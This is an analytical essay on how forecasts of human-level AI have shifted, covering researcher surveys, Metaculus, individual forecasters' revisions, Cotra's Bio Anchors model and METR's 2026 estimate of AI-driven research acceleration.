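Since the 1950s, people have predicted when human-level AI would arrive. For decades, these predictions came mostly from individuals who chose to publish them. Regular surveys of AI researchers began in 2016, and Metaculus has had a crowd forecast for AGI since 2020. Forecasts from these sources still differ by decades, but both the survey and Metaculus forecasts moved sharply earlier between 2022 and 2023.

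### Predictions before the surveys

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years, or by 1985, machines would be capable of any work a person can do.

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, draws on 257 predictions about AI collected by the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whether it was made in the 1960s or the 2000s. If predictions from every decade typically put human-level AI that far away, the slip rate is 1, as in the fusion joke.

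To get one date from each statement, Armstrong and Sotala took the midpoint of any range and the median of any group of experts. They left dates unchanged for predictions of partial AI or of AI far beyond human ability, reasoning that the two kinds were about equally common. They also had to decide whether a phrase like "during this century" meant a range or a deadline. For a statement made in 1970, a deadline gives 30 years and the midpoint of a range gives 15, so some of the clustering could depend on how they interpreted such phrases.

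The pattern is also weaker than its reputation, since almost two thirds of the predictions fell outside the 15-to-25-year band. AI Impacts, the research project behind the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, later reanalysed the collection and found that predictions made before and after 2000 had similar distributions, but that those made before 1980 were more optimistic.

People who publish a prediction are probably more optimistic than colleagues who don't. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists working in or near the field when machines would have adult human intelligence. Their answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Simon's dates therefore make his generation of experts look more overconfident than it was, and the change from his 20 years to the 45 years in the 2016 survey is poor evidence that experts' forecasts slipped.

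### The surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI goes to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance. The 2016 figure for occupations is converted from the "120 years" in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on that survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task (HLMI) | Machines can do every occupation |
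|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly moved from 2016 to 2022, even though those years included AlphaGo Zero and the release of GPT-3. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), which announced the 2022 results, described the forecast as about eight years shorter because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the date had moved only two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a shift of only one year, after data cleaning and corrections to small problems in the code.

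The date then moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months, a slip rate of roughly −10. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. Grace and colleagues also mention rival chatbots, open letters about AI risk and the first government moves toward regulation. With two surveys, we can't separate the effects of the systems and the publicity.

The chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by a fixed year is a better measure of how far opinion moved than the date at which the chance reaches 50%. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. The 2023 curve, as Adamczewski reproduces it, passes 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. If it flattens steadily, it gives a chance of between 56% and 74% by 2060. On that assumption, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier while the chance of HLMI by 2060 rose by only 6 to 24 percentage points.

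Dates for specific achievements changed much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average; 21 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later. The tasks ranged from folding laundry to writing a hit song, and researchers expected most of them within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, researchers seem to have changed their minds more about what would follow these tasks than about when the tasks would be achieved.

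The HLMI forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 in the 2016 survey, by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. Over the seven years, the 10% date moved two years later, while the 50% date moved 14 years earlier. Part of this difference is expected as time passes, because removing the probability assigned to years that have ended delays the 10% date more than the 50% date.

### Tasks and occupations

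Respondents asked about occupations gave far later dates than those asked about tasks, with a gap of 69 years in 2023. Yet the two questions describe nearly the same event. Both groups were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and since an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions produced different dates, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who got the occupations question had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may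 also have thought of physical work when reading about occupations but not when reading about HLMI, or may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instruction to consider only when it would be feasible.

The gap between the questions is five times the well-known 13-year shift. Comparing the 2022 date for occupations with the 2023 date for tasks would make AI seem 117 years closer, while comparing the 2022 date for tasks with the 2023 date for occupations would make it seem 56 years further away. Adamczewski found that tasks have had far more coverage than occupations, so most readers know only the earlier date. He proposes combining the two questions, and his method gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2073.

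Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved about 28 years later. It would be a mistake to read much into the second change, because the occupations date is extremely unstable.

In Adamczewski's version of the 2023 results, the chance of full automation reaches 50% in 2110 but does not reach 80% until 2843. The curve is so flat that a few respondents' answers can move the 50% date by decades.

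Respondents are also split on occupations. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. A date of 2116 falls between the two groups and matches the views of few people in either.

The 2023 shift is better supported, because the expected wait fell by about the same proportion in both questions. The wait for machines that can do every task fell from 38 years to 24, or 37%, and the wait for the automation of every occupation fell from 142 years to 93, or 35%. The difference in wording between respondents who name years and those who give probabilities doesn't explain the shift either. Those who give probabilities have always forecast later dates, but in 2023 even they put machines that can do every task 34 years away, sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 38 years.

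### Whether different researchers answered

AI Impacts surveys a new sample of researchers each time, and in 2023 it expanded from two publication venues to six. According to its *FAQ*, it wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 15% took part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which should have limited the overrepresentation of people with strong views on AI risk.

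Grace and colleagues found that the extra venues had no notable effect on opinion, but respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Even if the share of these respondents had risen from zero to 100%, the date would have moved by only about 11 years. The actual change in their share must have been far smaller, so most of the 13-year shift probably reflects researchers who changed their minds.

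That argument is weaker for comparisons with 2016. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, so about half had entered it after the first survey. Established researchers could therefore have changed their forecasts a lot between 2016 and 2022, and newcomers could have started with different ones, even though the overall change was small.

Between these two surveys, in 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers about an easier milestone than machines doing every task. They defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. The 50% date was 2060, close to the 2061 and 2060 from the surveys before and after, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable because of the different definition.

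AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that includes "sooner than we thought". At least one forecast, however, seems to have moved later. In 2023, researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2050. Todd reports that the median in the 2024 survey was about 2054. The two figures may come from different ways of combining answers, so the four-year delay could be an artefact, but there is no sign that researchers expected the breakthrough of September 2026.

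### A panel that answered twice

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids the problem of changing samples by surveying the same people again. In summer 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its members forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of forecasting world events) who took part both times.

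| Group | Mean expected level, 2025 | Mean expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes are small for nine months in which AI beat many forecasts. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by that much. Among 264 people, roughly 40 made large increases and 29 made large decreases. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur almost a quarter of the time. The evidence for a general rise comes mainly from smaller changes. For example, the share of experts who considered level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

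Nordhaus's test can't yet show whether the panel was responding late to old news, because there is only one revision per person. The test will be possible once the question is asked again. Superforecasters will be the more interesting group, because they moved about twice as far as experts and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups.

Forecasters who expect more impact from AI don't always expect AGI sooner. In the spring 2026 wave, superforecasters still expected less impact than experts did, but their median date for AGI was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. AGI here meant a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel also had to agree that such a system existed.

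The 2050 date applies only if that happens before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). Experts gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. This is only approximate, because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it shows that the condition alone makes the date about seven years earlier.

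The panel's date of 2050 is three years later than the 2023 survey's 2047, but the two define AGI too differently for this to show that experts pushed their forecasts back. The panel's definition leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to meet, but the panel's members must also recognise that a system has met it, which could take years.

### The Metaculus forecast

Metaculus's main AGI question, opened in 2020, is when someone will announce a single system that can pass four tests. The system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, and reach set scores on a broad exam and on programming problems. Forecasters predict earlier dates for Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI, which requires no robotics.

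| Date of forecast | Median arrival date | Approximate years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
| 29 November 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 2031 | 7 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 |

Forecast dates moved later through 2021, then much earlier in 2022. The figure for 29 November 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT, comes from *AI timelines* (2023) by Max Roser of Our World in Data. Roser wrote that the crowd had moved its dates much earlier that spring, when several breakthroughs came faster than many people had expected. In April, Google announced its language model PaLM and OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2. DeepMind's Gato followed in May.

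ChatGPT therefore can't have caused the largest part of the fall, though people associate it with shorter timelines more than any other event. Active forecasters had less to learn from it than the public did, because OpenAI had already released similar language models to developers. After ChatGPT, and then GPT-4 in March 2023, the Metaculus forecast moved from about 2040 to the early 2030s. Researchers' survey answers also moved earlier over much the same period, so the change wasn't limited to Metaculus users. But we can't tell from either record how much of the change came from GPT-4's abilities and how much from seeing 100 million people use a chatbot.

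In February 2026 the forecast date was still in the early 2030s, roughly where it had been in mid-2023, so the slip rate over that period was close to 0. Between December 2024 and February 2026 the date moved from 2031 to 2033, a slip rate of about 1.7, although rounding to whole years makes that figure uncertain.

Some of those two years came from time passing without an arrival. Suppose the crowd had given a 6% chance of arrival by February 2026, and about 5% to each year around the median. Once that date passed, removing the 6% and scaling up the rest would move the median to the point where the old forecast had reached 53%, a little over half a year later. The remaining year or more would need another explanation, such as disappointment with the reasoning models or slow progress in robotics.

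Because the Metaculus definition requires one system to pass all four tests, the arrival date depends on the last test passed. Once forecasters are confident that AI will soon reach the required exam and programming scores, further progress on either gives them little reason to move the date. AI could therefore improve rapidly at mathematics and software while the Metaculus date stayed the same, because forecasters were still waiting for a system that could pass the robotics test by building a model car.

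### The straight line to October 2025

According to a 2023 extrapolation of Metaculus forecasts, the predicted time until AGI was shrinking by 5.5 years per year. If that trend had continued in a straight line, it would have reached zero in October 2025. AGI had not arrived by then, and in February 2026 Metaculus forecasters still put it about seven years away.

The result depended heavily on the period chosen. Drawing a line through each successive pair of rows in the table gives these arrival dates.

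| Period used | Change in years away, per year | Where the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to November 2022 | About −14 | Early 2024 |
| November 2022 to December 2024 | About −5 | Early 2026 |
| December 2024 to February 2026 | Slightly positive | Never |

If the predicted number of years until arrival falls by more than one year per year, extending that trend gives an earlier arrival date than the forecasters do. Anyone who trusted the trend in 2023 should therefore have immediately moved their own forecast to 2025.

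The method would also have failed if it had used proportions instead of fixed amounts. From 2020 to December 2024, the number of years remaining until the crowd's predicted arrival date halved about every year and a half. If that pattern had continued, the crowd would have predicted arrival in about four years in February 2026, but it predicted about seven.

The line's failure is evidence against the strongest version of the catch-up reading, in which dates keep moving closer at their past speed. AI beat most forecasts of specific abilities over the same period, so the failure doesn't show that AI progressed slowly. It also doesn't show that the crowd's date was right. People who expected the forecast to move somewhat earlier after mid-2023 were right for a time. It reached 2031 by the end of 2024, but this was a small fraction of the movement the line implied.

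### Old forecasters or new ones

The Metaculus median can fall because forecasters revise their dates or because people with earlier dates join. Suppose 100 people give dates spread evenly between 2040 and 2100, so the median is 2070. If another 100 people join and all give dates before 2040, the median falls by about 30 years, to about 2040, even though nobody has revised their date.

Newcomers are less likely to have brought the median down to 2031. They would have to outnumber the original group, and more than half of them would need to expect AGI before 2031. This is possible on a site that grew quickly, especially since Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so people who stop updating their forecasts lose influence over time. But the newcomers would have to differ greatly from people who had followed the question for years, and to have expected AGI that early when they joined.

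When the forecast date moves earlier within days of an announcement, the change probably comes from people who were already forecasting, because membership usually changes more slowly. The shift in spring 2022, before chatbots became a popular subject, is therefore better evidence of people changing their minds than the shift after ChatGPT, which drew many newcomers and also gave existing forecasters something to react to.

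In surveys, researchers' dates also moved sharply earlier between 2022 and 2023, and a change in who responded cannot easily explain a shift that large. However, when a panel of the same people answered twice, most barely changed their forecasts. That is a reason for caution, though they were forecasting impact over a later and shorter period. Metaculus keeps each user's past forecasts, so it could settle much of the question of whether individuals changed their minds or the mix of forecasters changed. It could do this by plotting the median only for people who had forecast before 2022 and were still updating in 2024.

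## Forecasters who published their own changes of mind about AI

A few forecasters have published their own estimates of when AGI will arrive for years, often with a reason for each change. The Metaculus forecast can shift because new forecasters join, which can't happen with one person's estimates. The two most detailed series are Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, which their group, the AI Futures Project, compiled in January 2026. They now use "AGI" to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI.

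### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates

| When Kokotajlo gave the date | Median date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | None; inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | None; inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None, but he had joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between passing benchmarks and doing real work; slower gains from pretraining |
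| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | Progress slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None |

Most of the change in this series of forecasts came before 2021, where the record is weakest. The first two dates were inferred later, and the November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change the outcome. That point could come before or after AGI.

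From December 2022 to January 2025, Kokotajlo's date stayed at 2027, while the dates on Metaculus and in the researcher surveys moved years closer. He had written that things had gone mostly as he expected since he joined OpenAI, so GPT-4 probably gave him little reason to revise. During 2025, he pushed his date back by about three and a half years, a slip rate of about 3.5. A year passing without AGI explains only a few months of that change, unless he had thought AGI quite likely in 2025.

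In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the *AI 2027* scenario matched its author Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing in early 2024, but that the median had moved later by the time they published. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

| When Lifland gave the date | Median date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Close to another forecaster's published odds |
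| July 2022 | 2050 | AI beat his forecasts on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Unsure; probably GPT-4 and a revision by Cotra |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Unsure; partly time spent with people who gave earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from his team's model; high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of that model |
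| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |

In January 2026 his date was still 2035.

Few of these reasons are demonstrations in the ordinary sense. Lifland cites test results in 2022 and December 2024, but all four of his revisions from December 2024 onward also cite his team's own models. When he corrected the model in July 2025, the date moved partly because the team had made mistakes earlier, and that part of the change did not depend on any new AI release.

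Other people's opinions also influenced Lifland's forecasts. In 2021 he gave less weight to early arrival dates because he thought people who believed in them were more likely to go into AI safety. In 2024 he moved his own date three years earlier, partly because he had spent time with people in that field. He doesn't remember any good arguments from them, though they may have had some.

### How often one revision followed another in the same direction

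Before April 2026, Kokotajlo had changed his forecast date eight times, moving it earlier four times and then later four times. Six of the seven changes after his first were therefore in the same direction as the previous change. Lifland moved his date earlier five times and then later twice, so the same was true of five of the six changes after his first.

If each revision had been equally likely to continue or reverse the last one, at least 11 continuations in 13 would occur about 1% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a trend than it looks, because the count depends on how often someone writes a date down. Kokotajlo's "end of 2029", "about 2030" and "December 2030" came within five months and could be one change reported three times. Counting them as one leaves nine continuations in 11, and the probability rises to 3%. Starting his series in November 2020, to leave out the inferred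 dates, makes it seven in nine, and the probability rises to 9%.

Even 9% is too low, because the calculation treats the two series as independent, and they aren't. Lifland's argument helped move Kokotajlo's date in February 2025, and Lifland's own date moved later five months afterwards. A rational forecaster's median also tends to move later while AGI hasn't arrived.

The two men are also unusual forecasters, so their records can't show how AI forecasters behave in general. They work on the question full time and are known for early dates, and people whose dates have barely moved have less reason to publish a history of them. Their records do show how a run can arise. Kokotajlo's moves in 2025 look like one disappointment that he absorbed over most of a year, with each conversation or missed milestone adding to it. Someone who noticed this in August could have guessed the direction of the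 next two moves, but the same guess was wrong by April 2026.

### Fifteen forecasters compared

Other forecasters changed direction at about the same times. On the FutureSearch chart, most dates moved earlier until early 2025, later during 2025 and earlier again by April 2026. The economist Tamay Besiroglu was among the exceptions to the first move. The chart covers 13 people, FutureSearch itself and the Metaculus crowd, and includes only forecasters who had published at least two precise dates with some measure of uncertainty.

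The 15 entries are far from independent. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote *AI 2027* together, and Jurkovic worked on the argument that changed Kokotajlo's mind. Greenblatt and Cotra are also on the chart, and Lifland gives Cotra's revision as a probable reason for one of his own. FutureSearch's writer also chose people who seemed to have the best track records.

In 2025, forecast dates moved later even though AI progress had sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, writes that there were fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have raised time horizons on METR's tasks to eight hours by August. Instead, horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. That was about 50% faster than the longer-run rate but much slower than the very fast progress that had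 seemed possible, and the biggest new training runs had not produced very large jumps.

Greenblatt revised his forecast in 2026 for a more specific reason. According to Redwood Research, where he works, he had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times longer. He had been wrong about which tasks AI would be good at as well as about the pace, and readers can't tell those two errors apart from a single forecast date.

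### Cotra's 2020 model

One of the best-documented revisions concerns a model that Cotra published in 2020, known as Bio Anchors. It estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, mostly by comparison with the human brain and with evolution, and then how soon AI companies could afford that much. Computation here means "effective" computation, in which halving the number of operations needed for the same result counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

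The model's dates centred on the 2050s. In 2022 Cotra moved her own date to 2040, a slip rate of about −5 or steeper. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the model's inputs with what had happened since 2020, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts. Cotra and Davidson had been roughly right about chip spending and chip prices, but they had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, and the actual figure was closer to 200%.

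A rough calculation shows how much one input can matter. The gap between the training of GPT-3 in 2020 and the model's typical estimate for AGI was about 12 orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. At a constant yearly growth factor g, the wait is

12 ÷ log₁₀(g) years

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective computation | Wait from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the two models | 3.6 times | 21.6 years | About 2042 |
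| Algorithms corrected | 8.3 times | 13.1 years | About 2033 |
| Algorithms and hardware corrected | 10.7 times | 11.7 years | About 2032 |

The real models are more complicated, because companies can't increase their spending at the same rate forever. But when Crox put the corrected inputs into Davidson's version, the result was 2030. Most of the change in the date came from correcting the input for algorithms.

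Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. According to her main source, the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She lowered that rate because AGI seemed harder for researchers to optimise directly. Later research found that algorithms improve fastest on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain, so her adjustment was in the wrong direction.

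Cotra's model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now give. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised it for treating uncertain key inputs as single values, which made the range of dates too narrow. Cotra therefore misjudged the rate of progress and was too confident in her estimate of it. With a wider range, the same evidence would have required a smaller change of mind.

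### From January to August 2026

The AI Futures Project began publishing regular updates in 2026, covering several milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so valuable that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is the equivalent for the whole research staff. A third milestone, TED-AI, is broader still. The table lists the three separately.

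| Milestone and forecaster | January | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | | |
| Automated Coder, Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | | |
| SAR, Kokotajlo | | | End of 2028 | Likely in 2027 |
| TED-AI, Kokotajlo | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | | 35–65% chance before 2028 (whole team) |
| TED-AI, Lifland | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | | 35–65% chance before 2028 (whole team) |

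AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four main reasons for the April move. METR's revised set of tasks showed a faster trend. Three new models had continued that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, Kokotajlo also decided that an Automated Coder would need to complete one-year tasks 80% of the time, rather than three-year tasks.

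The last reason lowers the capability required, while the others concern the speed of progress. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if horizons double every four months. On that simple assumption, over a third of Kokotajlo's shift of about 17 months came from a judgement about how capable an Automated Coder has to be, which he could not have reached by measuring the trend.

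In August the dates became only slightly earlier, although the method changed a good deal. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* mainly used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift is u now, the Automated Coder needs U, and u − 1 doubles every D months, then

months to go = D × log₂[(U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives about 21 months, or spring 2028, close to his April date. He was struck that estimates from uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave about the same answer. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team admits that it may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed its views.

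Surveys of Anthropic's staff pointed to an earlier date. The average reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and after a correction for one unusually strong model, the implied doubling time was about 3.5 months. Starting from the April survey, that rate put the Automated Coder in early 2027. Kokotajlo discounted these figures because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and he chose a longer doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. This was a sensible way to treat weak evidence, but forecasters who defer to one another can all be slow to change their forecasts.

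### METR's estimate and the November update

METR staff then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to late October, interviewing about 15 people and studying internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

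Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

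Taking 80% of the extra speed gives the contribution of AI:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Using the figure of 1.4 for all developers would give a result of only about 1.3. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. On 10 November, five days after METR published its report, all of them forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who gave the earliest dates, had put the median at the end of 2028. The group calls METR's report the biggest single influence on the change.

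Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a speed-up of 1.7 or 2 implies far more help for each researcher than the figure suggests. Effective computation grows through better algorithms, at rate s, and through more training hardware, at rate c. Doubling the total growth rate while hardware growth stays the same requires algorithms to improve at a rate of 2s + c, or 2 + c/s times the old rate. Cotra puts that multiple at about 2.5 to 3, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figure.

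Researchers also need computers for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's final guess is about 10 times, which is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff had reported in informal polls.

Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of using the acceleration to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

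| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| The team's full model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

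The methods' agreement is less impressive than it looks, since several of them rely on Anthropic's data from the same few months. The earliest date also comes from the most fragile method, in which the team kept its old model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's figure. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, this removed more than 96% of the runs, and the rest had unusual combinations of inputs. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

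Under the martingale property, a forecaster can rationally make a big change of mind after an event with a forecast probability of 4%. It is harder to tell whether 4% was the right probability in the first place. Cotra's 2020 model also gave a low probability to what happened, which suggests that forecasters who build detailed models should widen the ranges those models produce.

### Late correction or overreaction

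Other prominent people moved their dates in the same weeks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI news, thinks the updates go in the right direction but that many people made them late: "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." AI companies had been describing their internal pace all year, so METR's finding should have been less surprising. The staff surveys that Kokotajlo discounted in August support this complaint, at least as it applies to him.

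Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overcorrecting, and puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%. The two criticisms are compatible, because a forecaster can be late to accept that progress has sped up and then read too much into the report that finally convinces them.

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then had second thoughts. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the calculations of AI's contribution assume that computing power for experiments grew at its usual rate. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more computing power. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, a model by Greenblatt implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in training hardware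 as a large part of the explanation, but had not ruled out faster growth in hardware for experiments.

The polls of Anthropic staff are also hard to believe. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. That implies a speed-up of about 1.3, which is probably too low for Anthropic because it leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave and comes from a different company. But the gap between 1.3 and 12 shows that this input is very uncertain.

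Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR's report, which covers AI research at one company, gives people who expect a long wait for AI that can do all cognitive work little reason to revise their TED-AI dates, even if it should change their SAR dates. These people often accept that AI research will be automated first, but think that progress in other fields will then depend on data that is slow to collect, and the report has no evidence about that.

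The SAR forecast can be tested in January 2028 if companies continue at full speed until then. If no such system exists at that point, the team will have been wrong about what it thought likely. But several of the companies' leaders have proposed agreeing to slow down, and if the companies do that first, nobody will be able to score the forecast, because it assumes they continue at full speed.

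## How AI forecasts have compared with events

Nobody can score forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher until at least 2028. But forecasters have predicted test scores, mathematical discoveries, company revenues and changes at work, and enough of those predictions can now be checked to look for a bias. Most forecasters underestimated AI on tests and in mathematics. Company leaders who predicted when AI would affect work mostly gave dates that were too early.

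### Tests and mathematics

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament with 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by then. The experts and the superforecasters had given these probabilities to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
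|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

According to Gizmodo, experts in 2022 expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI reached that level in July 2025.

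Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also badly underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, the experts' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Climate technology experts, like AI experts, expected more progress in their own field than superforecasters did, but this made the climate experts less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. AI experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters partly because specialists tend to expect fast progress in whatever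 they study.

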